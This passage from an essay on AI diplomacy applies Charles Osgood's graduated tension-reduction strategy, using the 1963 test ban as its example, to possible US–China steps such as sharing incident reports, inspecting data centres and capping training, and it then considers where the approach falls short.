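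The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed an answer to this objection in 1962, during the same argument about nuclear weapons. He suggested that a country announce a small conciliatory step in advance, carry it out on schedule and invite a response without demanding a particular one, while keeping enough strength to defend itself. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the country responds in proportion and has lost little. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and by early August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the test ban. Talks were already planned, so his announcement was only partly responsible.

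American AI companies might start by publishing their serious incidents in a standard form and inviting Chinese companies to do the same. Later, the two sides could exchange test results, allow visits to one data centre in each country, and then agree to a temporary cap on training that both can check. Chip controls could stay in place during the early steps, which should make the sequence easier for hawks to accept.

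Under this scheme, a hostile government can copy small steps without giving up much and wait, as the Purdue students did. Each round also takes time, which people who expect advanced AI soon don't think they have. The final step is much bigger than the ones before it, because a cap on training puts the lead at risk. Osgood's method can get two suspicious governments as far as inspections, but further progress depends mostly on the inspections.
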